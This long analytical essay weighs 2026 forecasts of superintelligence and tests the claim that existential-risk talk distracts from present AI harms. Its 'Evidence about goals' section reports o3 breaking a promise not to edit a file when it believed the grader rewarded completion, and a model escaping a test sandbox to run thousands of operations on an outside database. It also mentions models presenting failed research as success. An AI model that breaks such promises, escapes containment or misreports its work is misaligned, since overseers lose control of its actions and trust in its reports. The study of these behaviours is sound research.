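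An AI can speed up human researchers even if it can't do research alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this is happening at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

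### How far apart the forecasts are

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, an essay dated 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Much of the argument comes from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours. Patel grants that models have shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the aim is to understand. But AI companies mostly want methods that work, and a model running nonstop might find those by combining known ideas. The experiment at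 Epoch AI counts somewhat against this view, because a better training method is that sort of discovery and the models didn't find one.

Two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together two people who disagree about how soon superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep accelerating AI research for long with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed supply of data.

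Three people on one podcast are a small sample, and AI that matches every expert may still fall short of superintelligence. But even Erdil's forecast poses a problem for the premise that superintelligence is remote. If it came true, the White House report would have been right, because 2040 is 24 years after 2016. However, 2040 is only 14 years from now, and governments plan pensions and power stations further ahead than that.

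In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even conservative colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that people who once denied they could happen keep choosing new signs to wait for. Neither event proves that superintelligence is close, but they make it harder to treat "decades away" as the cautious default.

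### Evidence about goals

According to Häggström, a very capable machine is dangerous only if its goals differ from those of the people who build it. There is much less evidence about whether its goals would differ than about capability.

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores a model's output, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might score well because it aims at what its developers want or because it aims at whatever the grader rewards. When both aims lead to the same behavior, as they normally do, nobody can tell these models apart by watching them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them.

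Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that taught them opposite things about what the company's leaders valued and what the grader rewarded. One copy learned that the leaders valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Teaching a model only about the grader would have shown little, because the model might have inferred that its users wanted the same thing and acted to satisfy them rather than the grader.

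In one test, OpenAI's o3 had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file, but could then finish its task only by editing it. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026) reported in *当AI学会"看人下菜碟"* that a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The versions tested came from different stages of a training run without safety training, and the later ones sided more with the grader. The pattern may not be general, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same thing on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

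This is a long way from a takeover. The experimenters planted the beliefs, the conflict concerned a single file, and wanting a high score is not a plan to gain power. To attempt a takeover, a model would also have to care about its score outside training, work out that controlling people or computers would raise it, and gain that control before anyone stopped it. The experiment does support part of Häggström's third premise, namely that training can give a model an aim its developers did not choose. Ordinary tests can miss such an aim. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but expects the grader to notice, and so behaves exactly as intended for the wrong reason.

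One incident from July 2026 comes closer. 钛媒体 reports OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of its isolated environment during an internal safety test. It used a previously unknown software flaw to enter a live database at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and carried out more than 17,000 operations there before anyone noticed. The model was pursuing only a high test score, but it gained access nobody had given it because that access was useful, which is the kind of step Bostrom predicted.

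### The case against, as critics now make it

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and very little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Many papers define dangerous AI by consciousness or sentience. One predicts that machines will develop motives once they become aware of their own mortality.

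This criticism of those papers is often fair, but it is weaker against the better version of the argument, which does not depend on sentience. Bareis and colleagues excluded blogs, books and commentaries, which they note dominate the debate. They also ran their search in September 2024, before any of the results above.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges two of the best-known warnings of 2025, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi objects that after 60 years nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in a machine. People, not models, came up with every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. Progress is also getting more expensive. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while yearly gains on a standard test of knowledge fell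 from 16.1 points to 3.6.

The last point is weak, because scores on that test cannot exceed 100% and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The point about who makes the discoveries is better, and the Epoch AI experiment supports it a year later. But nobody would observe an intelligence explosion until it began, so its absence so far is little evidence of whether one is coming. Misaligned superintelligence is also not remote in El Louadi's own table, which places it "5-10+ years" away.

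In *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*), Mueller (2025) rejects the concept altogether, calling AGI an unscientific myth that distorts digital governance. People do use the term loosely, for anything from a machine that matches a competent office worker to one that outdoes every expert. But Häggström's premises don't contain it, and METR can measure how long a task a model completes without deciding whether the model is general. Mueller's objection is also hard to reconcile with Coeckelbergh's, because if AGI is too ill-defined to forecast, we can't say it is decades away either.

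### If AGI is near

Much of *AI Ethics* doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Its warning that people will rely on systems that are not intelligent enough, without understanding them, applies directly to the models at Epoch AI that presented failed research as success. Its objection to a benevolent machine ruler becomes more pressing, because people might have to decide whether to accept one. The suggestion that AGI may be impossible is now a much weaker reason to set the subject aside.

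The distraction claim also survives, but it becomes a claim about priorities. A person whom a biased system refuses a loan is worse off today whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2080, and may get less help if attention goes elsewhere. Still, calling superintelligence a distraction from such harms implies that it matters less or can wait. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, a critic has to show that the next hour of work or the next euro is better spent on present harms, for instance because they are more certain or easier to reduce. AI-risk proponents have to make the same comparison. In 2020 Coeckelbergh could largely avoid making it, because most experts he cited thought there was plenty of time.

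## Does the story draw attention from present harms?

Even if present harms matter more than superintelligence, talk about superintelligence might not draw attention away from them. The distraction claim is about cause and effect, so it has to be settled with evidence, and Coeckelbergh offered none.

A test of whether the superintelligence story draws attention from present harms has to specify whose attention it measures. A newspaper reader can worry about both, but a foundation that spends a grant on one can't spend it again on the other. The test also has to compare the attention present harms get with what they would have got if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. Comparing it with last year's attention isn't enough, because attention could have risen since then and still be lower than it would have been without the story. Finally, the test has to separate the story's effect from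 other causes. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made people talk more about AI of every kind, which could explain a good deal of what changed afterwards.

### The argument premise by premise

Torben Swoboda and six co-authors set out the critics' argument step by step in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
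2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

For each effect, Swoboda's group asks whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are also prominent in debates about AI policy. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024,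 where participants came overwhelmingly from industry. But executives dominate policy debates in other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing risks down.

Swoboda's group finds little evidence for the third effect. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically false pictures in February 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. Companies have brands to protect, so they can't talk only about the future. The group also argues against the fourth effect, noting that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

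On the second premise, the group argues that attention is not always zero-sum, but grants that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover. The group concludes that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported".

That is a fair verdict on the evidence critics had offered, but the distraction claim could still be true. Swoboda's group doesn't test its own explanation, ChatGPT, either. Distraction could also work in a way the four effects leave out, for instance if young researchers choose AI safety over AI ethics. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the examples deserve a second look. The Californian example is out of date, since the state has had a law on catastrophic AI risk in force since January 2026.

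### A fixed pool and a growing one

Häggström explains why concern about existential risk could either reduce or increase attention to AI's present harms. If the total attention people give to AI's effects on society is fixed, AI safety can gain attention only by taking it from AI ethics. But alarm about existential risk might also make people take the whole subject more seriously, and some of that new attention could go to present harms.

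Present harms can get a smaller share of attention and still get more attention overall, if the total grows enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that people give 100 units of attention to AI's dangers, and 60 of those go to present harms. Then superintelligence becomes a big story, and the share that goes to present harms falls to 40 per cent. If the total stays at 100, present harms get 40 units. If it grows to 120, they get 48, which is still less than before. At 150 they get the original 60, and at 180 they get 72.

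A falling share of news coverage therefore doesn't prove distraction, nor does a rising amount disprove it, since the total might have grown anyway. The example also ignores the size of the harms. If companies doubled the number of AI systems in use over the same period, 72 units might be too few even if the story distracted nobody.

Häggström expected to find each side accusing the other of stealing attention, but the calls for the other side to give up attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who considers a takeover the more serious threat, said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". AI safety researchers may be more generous, but we would also expect this pattern if AI ethics were losing attention, because the side gaining it would have little reason to complain.

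### What happened in 2023

The release of GPT-4, the pause letter and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers and executives made existential risk a major news story in spring 2023. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, compared how much attention present harms received before and after. Häggström thinks the results point "quite clearly" to a net gain for AI ethics that year.

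The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for most AI ethics researchers and organizations held steady or rose. Grunewald also estimated how searches for different terms moved together, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about the same amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

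Work on present harms did not lose its funding either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its five-year grant of 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The best evidence that the story did draw attention away was Britain's AI Safety Summit that month, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

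None of this isolates the effect of the story. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would probably have brought AI ethics more attention by themselves, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so an August award may reflect what they thought in the winter. The executive order lasted only until January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked it. Grunewald's measures make it hard to believe that interest in present harms collapsed in 2023, but they don't show whether it would have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

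### The survey experiments

Experiments avoid the problem of ChatGPT by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

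Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged, depending on the study, whether AI could cause various harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter.

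Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In February, it raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Overall, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

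One result does fit the distraction claim. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). In June, the larger sample showed a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its finding that no distraction appeared consistently. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

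The experiments also set participants a rather easy task, because the main questions used separate scales and let them give both kinds of risk a nine without choosing between them. Reading five headlines is not much like following years of news coverage. Still, an earlier student survey by Friedrich, which BlueDot Impact summarizes, had a similar result. Students who had been prompted to think about AI safety gave more support to solving the problems of AI ethics, as we would expect if the pool of attention grows.

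The press doesn't seem to have abandoned present harms either. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), news coverage puts more weight than research papers do on tangible social consequences, such as misinformation and economic or environmental damage. But comparing the press with researchers doesn't show what journalists would have covered if superintelligence had never become a story.

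### Money, staff and legislative time

A critic can accept all these surveys and reply that public opinion was never the main worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a September review, still treats the distraction claim as contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In support of the claim, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

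In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) quote *AI Ethics* in their case against concentrating on existential risk. They argue that headlines about extinction give the risk disproportionate weight and divert attention from problems such as algorithmic bias and threats to privacy. They do not measure this diversion, and a poll they cite counts against it. In that 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about AI in research, 58% said that it could entrench bias or discrimination and 55% that it could make fraud easier. These scientists were evidently still thinking about present problems in the year when talk of extinction was most prominent.

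In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, the German organization AlgorithmWatch reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found fewer research openings on societal impacts than on scenarios they consider speculative, though they give no count. In 2022, an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

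This evidence bears more directly on the distraction claim, because money and staff are limited. It shows that AI-risk proponents have resources and access to lawmakers, but not that anyone diverted those resources from work on present harms. The $336 million figure comes from a 2023 post, and Loi and colleagues do not compare it with spending on AI ethics or ask what the foundation would otherwise have funded. Similarly, we can learn from a fellowship who worked in the senator's office, but not which bills the senator dropped.

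The critics' better argument objects to how some longtermists weigh harms. They multiply even a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future lives. Present harms always come out smaller in that comparison, so people who reason this way would have grounds to move all available money from addressing present harms to preventing extinction. But AI-risk proponents such as Häggström can make their case without this calculation.

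### Laws and lawsuits in 2026

If existential risk had crowded present harms out of politics, we would expect lawmakers to have paid present harms little attention in 2026. American states did pass or prepare to enforce laws on catastrophic risk that year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In July, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

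Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

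So both kinds of danger got official attention in the same year, which counts against the idea that attention is a simple fixed pool. But the attorneys general did not have to compete with safety bills for legislative time, and they were responding to people who said ChatGPT had hurt them. Legislators might have passed stricter rules on automated hiring or lending if there had been no bills on catastrophic risk, but nobody can test this. The suits are also about chatbots harming their users, and a state can pursue them vigorously while still neglecting surveillance and biased decisions, which were among Coeckelbergh's main examples.

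Events seem to have prompted much of Congress's interest in AI. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links the new proposals to recent cyber incidents and the fear that developers could lose control of their models. Those lawmakers were reacting to something that had happened, so it would be odd to say a story had distracted them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April House roundtable where members discussed destruction, but also pornographic deepfakes and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots.

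### When the long-term risks lost

Coeckelbergh belonged to the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI (AI HLEG), where present harms drew attention from long-term risks. In December 2018, the group published draft ethics guidelines with a section on longer-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and self-improving AGI. The draft acknowledged that both seemed very distant and called for resources to reduce uncertainty about such risks. It also described the section as "highly controversial" and said that members had not agreed on it.

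The final guidelines, published in April 2019, kept a shorter passage on long-term concerns, although AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* says that the section had "disappeared completely". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, nevertheless complained in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, says he had helped Metzinger with text that did not make it into the final version.

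AlgorithmWatch also reports that industry representatives played down AI's risks in general and got the term "red lines", for uses of AI that nobody should allow, removed from the document. Attention to present harms therefore did not simply displace long-term concerns, since both lost ground and the members who wanted stronger language on either had the same opponents.

Coeckelbergh's part in the cut is unclear, because the draft does not name the members who disagreed. He and Metzinger later criticized the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*. The article's introduction asks whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

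### Is AI ethics a distraction too?

In chapter 12, Coeckelbergh asks why anyone should worry about AI in a world with poverty and climate change, a question that applies to his own work too. He answers that AI can make those problems worse, so AI ethics is partly about them. Jecker and colleagues point out that more powerful AI uses more energy, and that misinformation can weaken support for climate policy. They add that people in poor countries are often missing from AI training data, so systems may serve them badly.

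AI-risk proponents can give the same answer. A machine that took control and had no concern for people would harm the poor too, and an AI that helped someone design a pathogen could cause a pandemic. But the evidence differs, because data centres already use electricity, whereas the prediction of a takeover depends on Häggström's three premises. The answer gives Coeckelbergh only limited support too. Even if AI worsens poverty, an hour spent on AI ethics may not help poor people more than an hour spent on wells.

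Jecker and colleagues find it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely as AI to become existential risks. They don't support that assumption with numbers. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For a danger to the whole species, he suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5% chance of leading to an outcome such as extinction. Even if that guess is far too high, the risk would be hard to ignore under Price's principle. But the principle also applies to nuclear war, and it doesn't determine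 how to divide a budget between the risks.

AI-risk proponents can also argue that their work directly helps with present harms. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear killer machines face the same problem, because the leading companies do not know how to control their systems. This argument applies to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice against its maker's wishes, but not to surveillance, where the system may be doing exactly what its owner wants.

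Work on existential risk may compete more with poverty relief than with AI ethics. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time available, supports both charities for the global poor and work on existential risk. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, one of its founders, concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from the global poor to the prevention of existential risk. A donor with a fixed budget who agrees might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. It is less clear that the same donor would have paid for research on biased loan decisions. But that research also competes with poverty relief, since a foundation that funds it could have bought malaria nets instead.
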